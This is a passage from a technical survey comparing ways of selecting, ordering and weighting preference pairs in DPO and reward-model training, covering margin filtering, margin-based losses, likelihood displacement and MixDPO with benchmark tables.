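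Their examples suggest a third possibility, that Selective DPO's average gains hide a stronger reliance on coarse cues such as tone and length. In the three easiest pairs from the smaller dataset, the rejected response is childish chatter full of giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response has a similar tone and the rejected one is simply "Yes." Dropping the hard pairs removes such conflicts, so tone distinguishes chosen from rejected responses more consistently. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer responses, and its raw win rates rose more than its length-corrected ones.

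Dropping hard pairs can also weaken some of a model's skills. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on the GSM8K word problems before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical pairs, which are often among the hardest.

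### Close pairs and contradicted pairs

A high loss can mean that two responses are nearly tied, or that the trained policies clearly prefer the rejected one. Deng and colleagues separated these cases. They measured margins with an outside reward model and with the implicit rewards of a small DPO policy, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of each ranking. GPT-4 judged the results:

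| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Outside margin: widest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Outside margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Outside margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin: widest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
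| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Training on near-ties did 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with strongly negative margins did about 15 to 57 points worse. So most of the harm came from pairs whose labels conflicted with the scoring model's scores, and many of those labels are probably wrong. The training loss fell as quickly on these pairs as on those with large positive margins, so models learn a reversed preference easily. Sorting by absolute margin, as Lin and colleagues did, would therefore start with some of the most harmful pairs.

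Wide margins were not always safe either. On summaries, the pairs with the widest implicit margins gave a lower win rate than random ones. Deng and colleagues therefore combined the two measures. They converted each margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and calculated

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.7 that a pair's label is correct combine to 0.84, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5, so a pair ranks high only if neither measure strongly contradicts its label. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the top tenth of UltraFeedback reached a length-corrected win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.3% for all pairs and 12.3% for a random tenth. A tenth of pairs with similar responses, by another measure, reached 13.9%, slightly better than random. Some of the advantage of wide outside margins may arise because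 the reward model that selected the pairs and the GPT-4 judge probably rate the same kinds of responses highly.

### When the smallest gaps work best

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and recommends training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, measured with a policy that has already had preference training. This table shows the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench. Chat Hard is the part of that benchmark in which the wrong response often looks convincing.

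| Dataset | Overall, random 10% | Overall, smallest 10% | Overall, all pairs | Chat Hard, random 10% | Chat Hard, smallest 10% | Chat Hard, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 51.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 77.9% | 68.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

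Reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs beat those trained on random pairs on every dataset, with an advantage on Chat Hard that reached 12 to 14 points on two of them. On three datasets, they also beat models trained on the full data on Chat Hard. These results suggest that reward models learn something about subtle distinctions from small-gap pairs that they don't learn from large-gap ones. In reasoning, however, the selected pairs did 1 to 22 points worse than the full data. For policies trained with DPO, the gain over random selection was only about one point in length-corrected win rate.

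The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than these results. The argument is that small gaps give larger gradients, but the gaps come from the model that selects the pairs, not from the policy being trained. By the same argument, pairs with negative margins, which the selection rule includes, would be the most useful of all, although many of them have wrong labels.

Pairs with negative implicit margins were very harmful in Deng and colleagues' experiments. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the choice of scoring model may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on 2,000 pairs from the dataset itself, so a strongly negative margin meant that a pair contradicted the dataset's usual preferences. The other study used a policy from elsewhere, so a low margin may only have shown that the policy's preferences differed from the dataset's, and such a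 pair can still be informative to another model.

### How wide a gap needs to be

Some developers create wide gaps instead of searching for them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, paired a small model's responses with those of an even smaller one and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model about as capable as the better of the two, on these pairs. Training on responses from 3-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0.

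The difference between two responses can therefore teach a model something that neither response shows alone. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, a direction that points partly towards the right answer. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's, so the student usually improves if training stops early enough.

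These labels were noisy, since GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of them. Replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. If GPT-4o was mostly right, this much noise does a policy little harm when the labels are right on average. That makes it less likely that sorting helps mainly by postponing wrong labels.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with a dataset's average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off, so very wide gaps were unnecessary, at least as an average over a dataset. Early stages made up of best-against-worst pairs may therefore get little of their benefit from the extreme width of the gap.

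A model can also learn a crude cue from pairs that differ only slightly. In another experiment, a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response trained on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. It then wrote 81 per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. A difference of one heading was enough because the chosen response always had more, so starting with close pairs does not protect against learning length or formatting cues if those cues are just as consistent in the close pairs.

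### Putting the margin into the loss

Developers who want to keep every pair can change how much each one counts. *Llama 2* did this by subtracting a number $m$, set by the annotators' rating, from the predicted margin $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z - m)$$

One version set $m$ to 3 for pairs rated "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(m - z)$, where $z$ is the predicted margin, so a pair keeps much of its influence until $z$ exceeds $m$.

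*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) proposes multiplying the loss by $m$ instead, which gives the scaled loss $-m \log \sigma(z)$. Suppose that a reward model already ranks a pair correctly with a predicted margin of 1. The three losses then treat it as follows:

| Loss | Slight preference ($m=1$): loss | Slight preference: weight | Strong preference ($m=3$): loss | Strong preference: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
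| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| With a margin term | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Training treats the two preferences alike unless the loss includes the margin term, which more than triples the strong preference's weight. Scaling the loss has almost the same effect on this pair, but when the model makes a serious mistake, scaling can raise a pair's weight to 3, while the margin term can never raise it above 1.

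They also lead to different final scores. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true gap is $g$, and wrong labels carry the same $m$ as right ones. With a margin term, the upward and downward pulls balance when

$$\sigma(g)\,\sigma(m-z) = \sigma(-g)\,\sigma(m+z)$$

The predicted margin settles at about 1.6 when $g$ and $m$ are both 1, and at 5.9 when both are 3. The margin term therefore stretches the scores, especially for easy pairs. Scaling multiplies both pulls by the same number, so the predicted margin still settles at the true gap.

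In *Llama 2*, the margin term raised the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, mainly on pairs with clearly different responses. Larger values of $m$ helped a little more on those pairs but slightly hurt accuracy on the closest ones. Giving easy pairs more influence could have this effect if the model also learns a length preference from them. Meta stopped weighting pairs by margin for Llama 3 because the term's benefit had shrunk as the data grew, but it still selected pairs by filtering out those with similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

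Others carried the idea over to DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) subtracts an offset from DPO's predicted margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the offset as

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_c) - \text{score}(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a zero offset, the method is ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with human ratings, the offset raised the average win rate against human-written summaries. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) replaces human ratings with margins based on the reward model's confidence. Lambert lists further methods that use reward differences, including Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which builds reward-model scores into a DPO-style update,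 and REBEL, which uses a regression loss.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still trains its reward models with the scaled loss, citing earlier evidence that it works better than both the ordinary loss and the margin term. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests one reason is that scaling gives less influence to slight preferences, where annotation errors are more common. This is also the rival explanation for curricula, but the scaled loss doesn't rely on order, because it always counts a strong preference three times as much as a slight one.

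Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers have to choose all these numbers by hand. Their method learns thresholds $\zeta$ that divide predicted margins into bands, one for each rating. The probability of rating $k$, for a preference in the chosen response's favour, is

$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - z) - \sigma(\zeta_k - z)$$

If "better" covers the band from 1 to 3, a predicted margin of 2 gives that rating a probability of 46%, and a predicted margin of 5 gives it 10%. Training therefore lowers a margin of 5, whereas the ordinary, margin and scaled losses never lower the margin of a correctly ranked pair. If a reward model gives a close pair a wide margin because one response is much longer, this loss narrows the margin even when the longer response is better. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the hand-set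 ones on chat, reasoning and safety tests. It also predicted about 85% of held-out ratings to within one level. They did not test whether it reduces reliance on length.

### When both responses become less likely

Hard pairs might harm DPO even if every label is right. Training on two of the 21 datasets built by Geng and colleagues made the model worse. Both datasets paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from another large one (32 or 14 billion), so the responses were good and the gap between them was small. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely.

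This is the severe form of likelihood displacement, which the DPO loss allows. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −100 to −110 and the rejected response's falls from −100 to −130. With $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls, even though the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either.

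A single gradient step shows why similar responses are vulnerable. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so to a first approximation the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

This is negative when $\lVert g_c \rVert < \cos\phi\,\lVert g_r \rVert$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. If the responses are so similar that the cosine is 0.95, the rejected response's gradient needs to be only slightly more than 5% longer than the chosen one's, but at a cosine of 0.3 it has to be more than three times as long. The rejected response also becomes less likely under the same condition.

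Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement does the most harm when both responses are better than those the model can write, because training then makes good responses less likely. An easy-to-hard order could limit the damage if it leaves the close pairs until the learning rate is low, and dropping those pairs would prevent it.

### Sending close pairs to supervised fine-tuning

MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, keeps the close pairs but trains only on their chosen responses. It first runs DPO on the easier pairs, from wide rating gaps to narrow ones, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the close pairs. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so it avoids displacement on those pairs.

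They began by dividing UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and training LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. The raw and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 both fell from the easiest subset to the hardest. Training on easy pairs also converged faster and produced higher training accuracy and wider predicted margins. The subsets were equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain the decline. But each subset contained different pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of order.

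The next experiment compared random order with easy-to-hard order, using DPO throughout, and the sorted run did better. It did not test hard-to-easy order. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule. If a single schedule covered the whole run, the last 7,387 pairs, which were the hardest, got about 0.3% of the total step size, compared with the 12% they would have got in shuffled order. Sorted DPO would then have been almost the same as dropping those pairs, so its gain is weak evidence that order matters.

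The 7,387 pairs are those with rating gaps below 0.5, which MixDPO sends to supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues compared three endings after the same DPO stage on the easier pairs: continuing with DPO on the hard pairs, stopping, or imitating their chosen responses. Imitation gave the best length-corrected win rate without much loss in the raw one. The main results for LLaMA-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge, were:

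| Training | AlpacaEval, corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. With Mistral-7B, it beat ordinary DPO by about two points on both AlpacaEval measures and matched it on Arena-Hard. The gap between its raw and length-corrected win rates suggests that the model still wrote long responses. Selective DPO's raw win rate was again much higher than ordinary DPO's, but this advantage disappeared after correcting for length. With a stronger starting model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO's length-corrected win rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Its benefit depends heavily on the starting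 model and the judge.

MixDPO's win rate depended heavily on which pairs were used for imitation. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 lowered the corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, about where the model had started. In a robustness test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that the hardest were trained with DPO and the next hardest with imitation. The corrected win rate fell to 8.7%, although the overall order had barely changed. Most of MixDPO's advantage over ordinary DPO therefore seems to depend on which loss the hardest pairs get rather than on the sorting.

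#### Is displacement the reason?

Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to likelihood displacement, but their own comparisons raise doubts. They tried four other remedies: two modified losses, an added imitation term for every pair, and a filter for pairs likely to cause displacement. All four did worse than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, with corrected win rates between 4.3% and 8.1%. If displacement were the main problem, at least some of these remedies should have helped, although poor tuning could explain why they didn't.

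Imitation also makes wrong labels nearly harmless when two responses are almost equally good, because it hardly matters which one the policy copies, whereas DPO on a mislabelled pair lowers the probability of the better response. MixDPO could therefore work by avoiding displacement, by limiting the harm from wrong labels, or both. Either way, it can't teach the policy to tell two close responses apart, because the policy never compares them.

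When Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, the effect depended on the model. LLaMA-3-8B ended below its starting win rates and Mistral-7B ended slightly above them, whether both responses were good or both were bad.

### Which curriculum gains could come from reduced influence

Several gains from sorting fit this explanation. In the dual-difficulty study by Li and colleagues, the decaying learning rate probably reduced the influence of the closest pairs more than the scaled loss's three-to-one weighting would. In the safety experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the growing pool nearly left out the hardest pairs. Reduced influence could also explain why hard-to-easy order often performs worst, since under a decaying rate it gives the hard pairs the largest steps.

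It does not explain the image experiments by Croitoru and colleagues well, because the close pairs in them lost little influence. Reversed labels also cannot explain all of the gains in the reward models for logical formulas, though some of the hard pairs may still have been beyond the models' capacity.

The reduced influence of close pairs also can't easily explain improvement on fine distinctions. Reward models trained only on close pairs did better on Chat Hard than those trained on random pairs. The reward models that Lin and colleagues trained with a curriculum improved most on the pairs that annotators had been least sure about. If training order contributed to that improvement, it probably helped the models learn from close pairs, which dropping or down-weighting those pairs would not do.
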